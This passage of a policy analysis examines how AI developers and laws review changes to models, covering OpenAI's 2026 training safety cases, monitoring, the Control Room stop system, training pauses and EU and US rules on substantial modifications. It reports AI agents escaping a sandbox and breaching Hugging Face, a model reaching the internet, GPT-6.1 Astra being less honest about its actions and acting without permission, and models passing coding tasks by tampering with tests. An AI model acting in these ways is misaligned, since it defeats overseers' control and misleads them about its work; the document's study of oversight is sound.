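Reviewers should look at new permissions when the addition is a browser or access to a mailbox, but doing so would not have caught either problem here. The April update changed when ChatGPT saved memories, which might have led a reviewer to ask about privacy, but probably not about flattery. The permissions a system already has matter more. Grok could post in public without a person checking each reply, so a bad instruction reached strangers within minutes. Lighter screening could be enough for an assistant that only drafts replies for an employee to read.

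I would use the type of change, defined by what reaches the model, to decide which changes need screening, and then a quick behavior test to separate the trivial ones from the rest. A change that adds permissions should go to full review whatever the test shows. These rules would have stopped both Grok faults if the software had enforced them and the July test had included hateful threads, but they would have sent the GPT-4o update to the same review that approved it.

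The rule also needs an exception for emergencies. OpenAI's repair on that Sunday night was itself an edit to the system prompt of a product that 500 million people used every week, and waiting for a full review would have left the faulty version in place longer. A company can run the quick test, release the repair and complete the review afterwards, as long as it is ready to restore the old prompt.

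## Approval to continue training: OpenAI's reviews in 2026

A safety review just before release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during training or testing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next few months, OpenAI extended its safety reviews to cover training, so its researchers now need approval to continue training a frontier model as well as to release it.

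### What OpenAI's rules covered before

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reached "Critical" capability, the level above the "High" rating OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent in biology. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, allowed for risk assessment at any point in a model's life, but its risk modelling was meant to inform evaluations before deployment. Sam Altman wrote in September that frameworks like these had focused on deploying finished models, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

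Buhl and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they counted training as development.

OpenAI had also seen a smaller failure of its existing tests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. When a limited number of staff used it, it failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to write new tests.

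### From research to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what a program can reach. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. External deployment makes it available to other people and organizations. The model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

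OpenAI describes four layers of protection and relies on them to different degrees at each stage. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend), it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, alignment and system-level controls become more important. At each stage, reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

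Judging capabilities and access together makes sense because the same model can be given more access later. OpenAI trains frontier models with no live internet connection. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, explains that once a model reaches internal deployment, employees can let it use more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure. Good behavior in a sealed sandbox is weak evidence of how the model will behave with that access.

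In the post, OpenAI says that the decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, its internal committee, and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee, but it doesn't specify which decisions must go to either body.

### The evidence for a training run

The most detailed requirements apply to reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

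Two weeks earlier, Altman had described a narrower rule, under which OpenAI wrote safety cases before training runs that it expected to meaningfully raise a model's capabilities. That rule requires someone to predict a run's effect before deciding whether to review it, and a wrong prediction would let a dangerous run go unreviewed. Requiring documentation for every frontier run avoids this problem but adds paperwork for routine runs.

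The technical evidence covers alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, the team looks for training tasks that reward the wrong behavior, such as a coding task that a model can pass by tampering with the tests. Agents and human reviewers check the tasks, and the team adjusts the graders (the programs that score the model) to penalize such tricks. The team also tracks whether the model recognizes that it is being tested, and crossing set thresholds blocks further progress. Automated graders should not have access to the model's written reasoning, because training could then reward reasoning that merely looks innocent and make the monitors that read it less useful.

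To test containment, the team uses partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox and every service the model could access during training. This testing could be dangerous, so it requires a separate safety analysis. The team also stores records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can edit, so that a later investigation can rely on them.

OpenAI wants its monitoring to have high recall, meaning that it should catch nearly all misaligned actions of known kinds even if it raises some false alarms. A high-priority alert goes to a person on call, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges the alert in time.

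Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the system after the incident and knew what the attack looked like. A second case, from September, is better evidence because it happened during live training. When a model reached the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later.

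### Dissent and approval

Bu (卜) describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. After the training team writes its case, a member of another team looks for flaws in it, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

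A written dissent would have helped with the GPT-4o update, where testers felt that something was off but nobody formally objected. However, a dissenter has no veto, so the approvers can let the run go ahead despite a strong objection.

Three vetoes are also worth less than they appear if the approvers share the same information. Suppose each approver has a 40% chance of missing a serious flaw. If they examine the case independently, the chance that all three miss it is

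$$0.4^3 = 6.4\%$$

If all three rely on the same summary from the training team, the chance could be close to 40%.

They may also have similar incentives. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a July 2026 newsletter article by aidatumpoint, describes a reorganization that put OpenAI's safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer. If that structure still applies, the executive responsible for producing new models is senior to the people meant to check them. To address this, OpenAI makes the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and any incident response, and includes this in their performance reviews. That should help, though it gives those leaders a reason to understate incidents as well as to prevent them.

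In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the vetoes but would also give them to the board and technical staff, so that they aren't all held by one level of management. An engineer who works on the model every day may notice something that isn't in the documents.

### Stopping a run and undoing it

The guidelines call for a ready plan to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security hole. In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can enforce such a pause. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job gets an identification number. When a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Within 35 seconds of a stop order, the software starts refusing all further requests.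 It also refuses every request if Control Room fails.

Control Room also requires each research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. OpenAI has built this check into the software that every job must use, so it is much harder to get around than xAI's review process for Grok's system prompt, which an employee could bypass. But the software can check only that an approved safety case exists, so a job linked to a poor one will still run.

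The 35-second limit starts when Control Room receives the order. In the September incident, about 18 minutes passed before anyone began to review the alert, so faster detection and decisions would save far more time than a faster switch. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, published on December 3, notes that OpenAI had released no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often it had stopped jobs or how many stops were false alarms.

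A company can roll back a training run by returning to an earlier copy of the model, but the model in training may already have produced data for other models or graded their answers. If it turned out to be misaligned, restoring the earlier copy would not remove the fault from the models that learned from it. The guidelines therefore call for a way to find every such use and remove its effects in that case, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

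### Residual risk and investigations

The guidelines also call for a complete account of residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Mowshowitz worries about what he calls "the enumeration pattern", in which a team lists the dangers it knows about and addresses each one. The resulting document may be convincing but omit the most important danger. The dissent should help, because someone from another team may think of different dangers.

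A complete list still doesn't define how much risk is too much. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues set a fixed limit on the yearly chance of a catastrophe, but Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's guidelines mentions no comparable figure. Without one, two approvers could agree on every fact in a safety case and still disagree about whether to approve it.

After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by changing one part of the training at a time, much as xAI did with Grok's instructions, or by regenerating the model's responses to see what varies. Employees get regular updates and can ask to see the original records. OpenAI would notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ends.

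Mowshowitz would also count an attempted escape as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. A sandbox that has stopped 50 attempts may be very good, but the attempts are evidence that the model is badly aligned, and a reviewer who hears only about successful escapes would never learn of them. Airlines and regulators study near misses for the same reason.

### The training pauses

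OpenAI stopped or delayed training several times in 2026, partly while it was still writing these rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August, attributes the first pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What it did or required before restarting |
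|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Strengthened and attacked its own research environments, and expanded monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date given in the August post | Smaller runs to study the model's behavior, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment |
| Astra training and tests that fell short of the new security standard | Until each job met it | A move to a more secure environment, with safety research first |
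| Training and testing of its most capable models, in September | 11 days | Safety and security work, with models cut off from the internet |

The largest run had the most demanding conditions, which resemble a staged release. OpenAI trained at a smaller scale first and used the results to decide whether to continue. The weakness of this approach is that larger runs can produce abilities that don't appear in smaller ones, and OpenAI cites "emergent complexity" as a reason AI safety cases are hard to make rigorous.

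OpenAI also changed how it handles unclear evidence. It had gone ahead with GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. Under the August rules, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false.

The September pause followed the incident in which a model in training reached the internet. Training resumed on October 1, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI had published its guidelines only three days earlier and described them as still being put into practice. It was already writing safety cases, so the restarted runs may well have had them, but outsiders can't tell how many of the new requirements those documents met.

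### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra soon after GPT-6 Astra, but dropped the release in late September because the new model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz that the model was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead with a task without asking permission. She said it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

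This was the kind of decision OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o update. OpenAI was also right to compare GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. The new model might have passed a fixed standard written for older models, but a user moving from GPT-6 Astra would have got a less trustworthy agent. OpenAI didn't announce a margin in advance, so nobody outside the company can say how much worse the model would have had to be to fail a non-inferiority test.

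The decision was probably easier than the GPT-4o one. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so customers already had a recent model, and an agent that exceeds its instructions annoys the companies paying for it. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. The decision would be harder for a model that customers love and that does badly only on safety tests they never see.

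OpenAI hopes to create later versions of GPT-6 by applying more reinforcement learning to the same base model. This is reasonable if the faults came from the last round of training, but they could return if they came from the base model. OpenAI should state in the safety case for the next run which explanation the evidence supports.

### What the reviews and pauses cost

OpenAI has said that meeting the stricter security standards took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research, but it hasn't given a dollar figure for the costs. Greg Brockman, its president, said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a push to improve security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Those engineers worked on securing systems instead, which delayed the projects.

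The most precise figure is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring would add 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. (Inference is the computing a model does when it produces output.) The increase for a whole training run depends on how much of its compute goes to inference that needs monitoring. If that share were 60%, monitoring would add 12% to the total. The increase in compute also varies from job to job.

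Delay could easily matter more to OpenAI than computing costs. The two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days, although they covered different work and some research continued. In November, OpenAI said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". It did not know whether its rivals were following similar standards.

### Anthropic's policy and its own pauses

Anthropic used to have the stronger written commitment. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares the main companies' policies that year. For high-risk models, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for an affirmative case that identified the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk decisions went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic also pledged in the policy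 to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It would publish safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) describes the change as a downgrade made under competitive pressure.

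A reasonable argument for the condition is that if the most careful company stops while the others continue, a less careful one will build the next frontier model. But the condition makes a pause least likely when companies are closest together, which is when they are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also has to judge for itself how large its lead is.

Anthropic also paused some work, despite its weaker pledge. At the end of August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These pauses were narrower than OpenAI's because other training could continue. Both companies seem to have acted more because of what their models were doing than because a written policy required it, so a policy's wording may be a poor guide to what its author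 will do in an emergency.

After OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had a clear enough lead to hold back its next large models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. He wanted Anthropic to do this without announcing it, because an agreement between competitors to slow down could cause legal trouble.

### Whether these documents are safety cases

The term "safety case" comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and some people who work on safety in those fields doubt that AI companies have earned the right to use it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares frontier AI safety cases with established safety practice and describes the limits of the AI versions. The paper appeared in March, before OpenAI's guidelines, but its definition of a safety case is a useful test of them because it requires the argument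 to be defensible and the system to be acceptably safe in a given context.

OpenAI's guidelines are strongest on "defensible". A dissent that the team must answer, several vetoes and records that nobody can edit make it harder for a weak argument to pass review. The guidelines are weaker on "acceptably safe" because the approvers have no published limit to apply. "A given context" is the hardest part for any AI company, because the safety case stays in force while training changes the model that the approvers considered. The guidelines partly address this by requiring documentation before a run can continue, and a pause when new findings undermine that documentation.

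Long (2026) thinks the difficulty is more fundamental, as he argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Long is a doctoral student in the safety assurance group at the University of York, where Feakins and colleagues also work. Engineers begin a safety case by drawing a boundary around the system. A boundary that is too narrow leaves out risks they are responsible for, and one that is too wide includes risks they can't control. They then argue that the system is safe in the conditions it was designed for, usually assuming that people use it as intended. Long argues that it isn't clear how to apply these methods to advanced AI, or whether they would work.

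A training sandbox shows why this is plausible. An engineer can draw the boundary at the sandbox wall, but a capable model may try to get through it. Ordinary safety cases can leave out deliberate attacks because they deal with faults and accidents, whereas here the possible attacker is the model, which is part of the system.

OpenAI concedes much of this. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. That is a fair reply to the charge of overclaiming, since an imperfect document with a dissent attached is better than none. Mowshowitz largely agrees. He doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, but thinks OpenAI should follow them anyway.

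But the caveat is easy to miss. By November, Control Room required research jobs to have "an approved safety case", and a reader who hadn't seen the September post would assume that OpenAI had reached the standard it was still working towards. A more modest name for the documents, such as "training risk reviews", would make the caveat unnecessary.

David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company. In October he argued in The Atlantic that AI companies needed the redundant safeguards of nuclear plants and busy airports, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He thought the main problem was a culture of rushing from one launch to the next, which new rules alone wouldn't fix. The pauses are some evidence that OpenAI can slow down, but all of them came after something had gone wrong.

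### Who can overrule OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (2025) describes the group as an employee-chaired committee whose leaders serve one-year terms.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power, since it can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. The training guidelines give it access to the safety cases, which is weaker than a veto. Its members sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, so they are independent of the training teams but not of OpenAI.

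Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined the committee in September and is unlikely to approve everything he is asked to review. The day after he joined, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). He also wanted outsiders to judge AI companies by verifiable behavior and results.

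In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz gives the terms for Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims, including that training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers' safeguards and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert them. Apollo will publish its conclusions, along with any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

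These are good conditions for finding out whether a safety case is true. But the assessors can't stop a training run, and Mowshowitz thinks their access falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. They could still influence OpenAI, because a bad report would embarrass it.

Only a court or a law can stop OpenAI against its will. In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. A judge ruling on that request would have much less technical information than the executives who hold the vetoes.

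### Shared thresholds

On November 30, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry agree on when developers should stop and check their safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far AI surpasses people. These limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can reliably monitor the model. The proposal builds on an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published eight days earlier (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)).

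OpenAI would measure progress mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next at position $i$, the perplexity over $N$ pieces is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4.

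Perplexity is useful because it is a single number that is hard to dispute, provided everyone uses the same text and divides it up the same way. OpenAI has published its own figures over time to encourage this consistency. But reinforcement learning, the stage covered by OpenAI's guidelines, can make a model much better at acting as an agent without making it better at predicting text. GPT-6.1 Astra and its planned successors share a base model, so a threshold based on that model's perplexity would not distinguish between them. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and judging agents would depend mostly on those.

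### Whether a more capable model is needed

No step in OpenAI's reviews requires evidence that a training run is needed. An approver asks whether the run is safe enough, and the reason for it can simply be that it should produce a better model. OpenAI believes it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and mentions scientific discovery, new treatments for diseases and defence against cyberattacks. These are worthwhile goals, but OpenAI doesn't show that a given run is necessary to reach them.

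Altman came closer to the question when he introduced the November proposal. He wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming (Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*). But that decision is about how much risk people will tolerate, and they could be comfortable with a model they don't need. In an earlier post about AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement, OpenAI said the decision to proceed should depend partly on "informed democratic choices" about the benefits and risks (Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). An informed choice about benefits would need some evidence of what the new system could do that existing ones can't.

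Such evidence is harder to get for a training run than for a browser. A developer can test an assistant with and without a browser before releasing it. The model that a training run would produce doesn't exist yet, so the developer would have to forecast the benefit from smaller runs, as OpenAI did for safety in August.

If the stated goal is to find security flaws in hospital software, OpenAI could compare the small trial model with its current model given ten times as long to work, and with a narrow model trained only to find flaws. If the narrow model finds nearly as many flaws as the trial model, the hospitals don't need the larger training run. OpenAI might still want the run for other reasons, but it would then have to explain them to the people approving it.

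## When the law treats a changed AI system as a new one

OpenAI wrote its own rules for approving training runs and can rewrite them. Companies can't change the rules in the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so each law has to specify which changes to an AI system matter. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that a company changes enough counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. The two American laws only require a new public report.

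### What counts as a substantial modification

Under the AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, education and law enforcement. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment. The Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3*, defines this as demonstrating whether the system fulfils the requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

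Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system is on the market or in use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4), even if the changed system stays with its current user. For systems that continue to learn after release, the European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.

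The EU AI Act's treatment of planned changes resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, but the FDA reviews a plan before a company can use it. Under Article 43(2) of the Act, the makers of most Annex III systems, including recruitment tools, assess their own systems without an outside body. A vendor of recruitment software therefore writes the plan, approves it and decides whether each later change fits it.

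It isn't clear which systems "continue to learn". Recital 128, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, describes them as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions, so a model that engineers retrain by hand once a year may not qualify. This probably matters little in practice, because Article 3(23)'s definition of "substantial modification" excludes any change the provider planned in the first assessment.

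### Three changes to a recruitment tool

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a retailer that buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The examples below adapt that case.

Suppose the vendor retrains the tool each year on the last twelve months of applications. Its documentation permits this as long as the tool shortlists women at no less than 90% of the rate for men (an invented figure, since the Act doesn't prescribe a limit). If the retrained tool shortlists 30% of men and 28% of women, the ratio is 93% and the vendor can release it without a new assessment. If it shortlists only 24% of women, the ratio is 80%, and the vendor has to discard that version or treat it as an unplanned change. Such a change is almost certainly a substantial modification because it affects the tool's compliance on bias.

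Now suppose the vendor adds attendance records for applicants who have worked for the retailer before. The purpose stays the same, but the tool may now mark down people who were often ill or who cared for a relative. This seems likely to be a substantial modification unless the first assessment covered such records. CERRE reaches that conclusion for a retailer that adds attendance data, video analysis and a new purpose all at once, but regards cases with only one of these elements as more ambiguous.

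The third change, in which the retailer starts using the tool to choose which employees to promote, is the clearest case because Annex III lists promotion separately from recruitment. CERRE thinks a move from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial. Since the retailer made the change, it becomes the provider of the modified system and must do the new assessment. The original vendor must give it the necessary information and technical access, unless the vendor had clearly ruled out such changes. Extending the tool from shop jobs to every job the retailer advertises would be harder to classify, because the tool would still be used for recruitment.

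A company can become a provider without altering any software. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of using a general-purpose tool to create an agent that sifts CVs. There is no earlier assessment to serve as a baseline in such a case, so the outcome depends only on whether the new purpose is high-risk. It is a borderline case when HR staff use a chatbot to summarise CVs but rank the candidates themselves.

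### How large an effect has to be

The definition doesn't specify how much a change must affect compliance. Recital 128 makes the threshold even less clear by including changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system. Read literally, this would cover very many updates. Aviation's test for a significant change also requires judgment, but the FAA has published examples of how it applies the test.

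CERRE wants the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees much of the Act, to publish something similar. It proposes listing changes that do and don't count, and classifying changes by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the people responsible for oversight. A revised system prompt that unlocks new abilities would be listed as a system change to check, so a company couldn't dismiss it as a text edit. The Commission was preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to CERRE, but none seem to have appeared since.

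Clearer thresholds would still leave a problem with linked systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second program uses that estimate to decide how closely to monitor the patient afterwards. The first program's vendor retrains it within its documented plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the second program's alarms were calibrated to the old estimates, so it may now miss patients whose condition is getting worse. The hospital's care may have become less safe even though neither program has undergone a substantial modification.

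The Commission's draft guidelines for deciding which AI systems are high-risk may help. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that they treat linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Extending this rule to modifications would make someone responsible for all the linked systems, though the hospital might be the only party that knows how they fit together.

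Trials on real users raise a similar difficulty. A vendor might send 5% of applicants to a new version of the recruitment tool and compare the results. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such tests for high-risk systems under a registered plan with informed consent, among other safeguards. These conditions are much stricter than those in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o. They make sense for hiring, where a faulty test version can keep somebody from getting a job.

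### The new dates and the older systems

These duties don't apply to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties for Annex III systems had been due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2, 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2, 2028.

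The amendment also clarifies that if a vendor lawfully sells at least one copy of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. If the design undergoes a "significant change", the system must meet all the new requirements, including the conformity assessment.

This gives vendors a reason to release products just before the deadline and then leave them alone. A vendor that finds a way in 2028 to make its recruitment tool fairer might have to put the whole tool through an assessment before releasing the improvement. Exempting products already on sale is normal and avoids the disruption of making every vendor comply at once, but this exemption has no general expiry date, so it rewards the vendors that improve their tools least. The regulation also leaves unclear whether a significant design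 change is the same as a substantial modification.

### Modified general-purpose models

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025. Many companies fine-tune somebody else's model, training it further on their own data, so the law needs a test for when such a company becomes a provider itself.

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies an AI model becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The indicative threshold is a modification that uses a third of the computation used to train the original.

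The computation needed to train a language model is roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, it trains on. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens would therefore take

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, and the threshold would be $10^{25}$. A hospital group that fine-tuned this model on a billion tokens of medical notes would use about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or roughly one eight-thousandth of the threshold. It would need over eight trillion tokens to reach it. If a company can't find out how much computation went into the original, it uses fixed figures instead: a third of $10^{25}$ for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other.

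The threshold is easy to apply, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently reach it. But computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. A screening rule based on the number of words changed in a system prompt would have the same flaw. Since the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still treat a small but dangerous modification as significant.

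When a company modifies its own model, however, the guidelines treat all later development from the same large initial training run as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. The later versions of GPT-6 that OpenAI hopes to make from one base model would therefore not count as new models in Europe. OpenAI's obligations to the regulator after each change depend mostly on the Code of Practice.

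### What the Code of Practice requires after a change

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. For each such model, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the company considers the risks acceptable.

The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include changes to the model's capabilities through further training, access to additional tools and new uses, as well as changes in its propensities (how it tends to behave). If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

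The Code therefore covers additions like the browser in ChatGPT agent, even when the model itself stays the same. This is a strength because such an addition needs almost no training computation, so it would never reach the threshold for modified models. The provider still decides whether the change is material, and it doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules for general-purpose models.

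A company must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These regular updates could catch a series of small changes, none of which seemed material at the time.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the involvement of outside evaluators.

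SB 53 doesn't define a substantial modification. Instead, each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is large enough to need a new report. This lets the company choose the standard it will have to meet, but because the standard is public, outsiders can at least judge whether the company follows it. Lawmakers probably couldn't have written a technical test that would still work after several years.

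The duty is also tied to the model. A developer that gives an unchanged model a browser could argue that it hasn't modified the model and so owes no new report. A European regulator applying the Code would have a much easier case for requiring one.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a developer would have had to judge whether a changed model was safe enough to release. Later amendments dropped this prohibition and brought the law close to California's, including the reports for new and substantially modified models. The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, mainly requires developers to publish their findings about a changed model.

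### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to show how it meets the Californian law and the European Code. The document serves as the safety framework California requires and as the public summary of the fuller framework OpenAI maintains under the Code.

The framework sets out three kinds of check to carry out the legal duties. First, OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risk has materially changed, to help it decide whether it needs more safeguards or an updated Model Report. Second, if it has reasonable grounds to believe its case for accepting a model's systemic risks no longer holds, it carries out a systemic risk assessment and updates the report as appropriate. Third, it decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

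OpenAI will skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The first exception handles gradual change fairly well because OpenAI compares the model with the version at the last update, so several small improvements count together. The comparison starts again after each update, so OpenAI must reconsider the risk, but the framework doesn't limit how much the model can change over several years.

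This exception is also looser than the Code's. The Code lets a company skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and access to tools have not changed. OpenAI's version requires only that capabilities have not "materially" changed. A model that had become more flattering, as GPT-4o did, or had gained a new tool could qualify for OpenAI's exception but not the Code's. OpenAI's example of a change that triggers an update outside this schedule does include riskier integrations with its other products, which may cover most new tools. But the public framework doesn't state that OpenAI must finish the assessment before it releases a deliberate change.

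The framework doesn't give a clear criterion for California either. It never defines a substantially modified model, and its rules on updating reports refer specifically to models covered by the EU Act. The closest it comes to a definition is its list of occasions for lighter tests.

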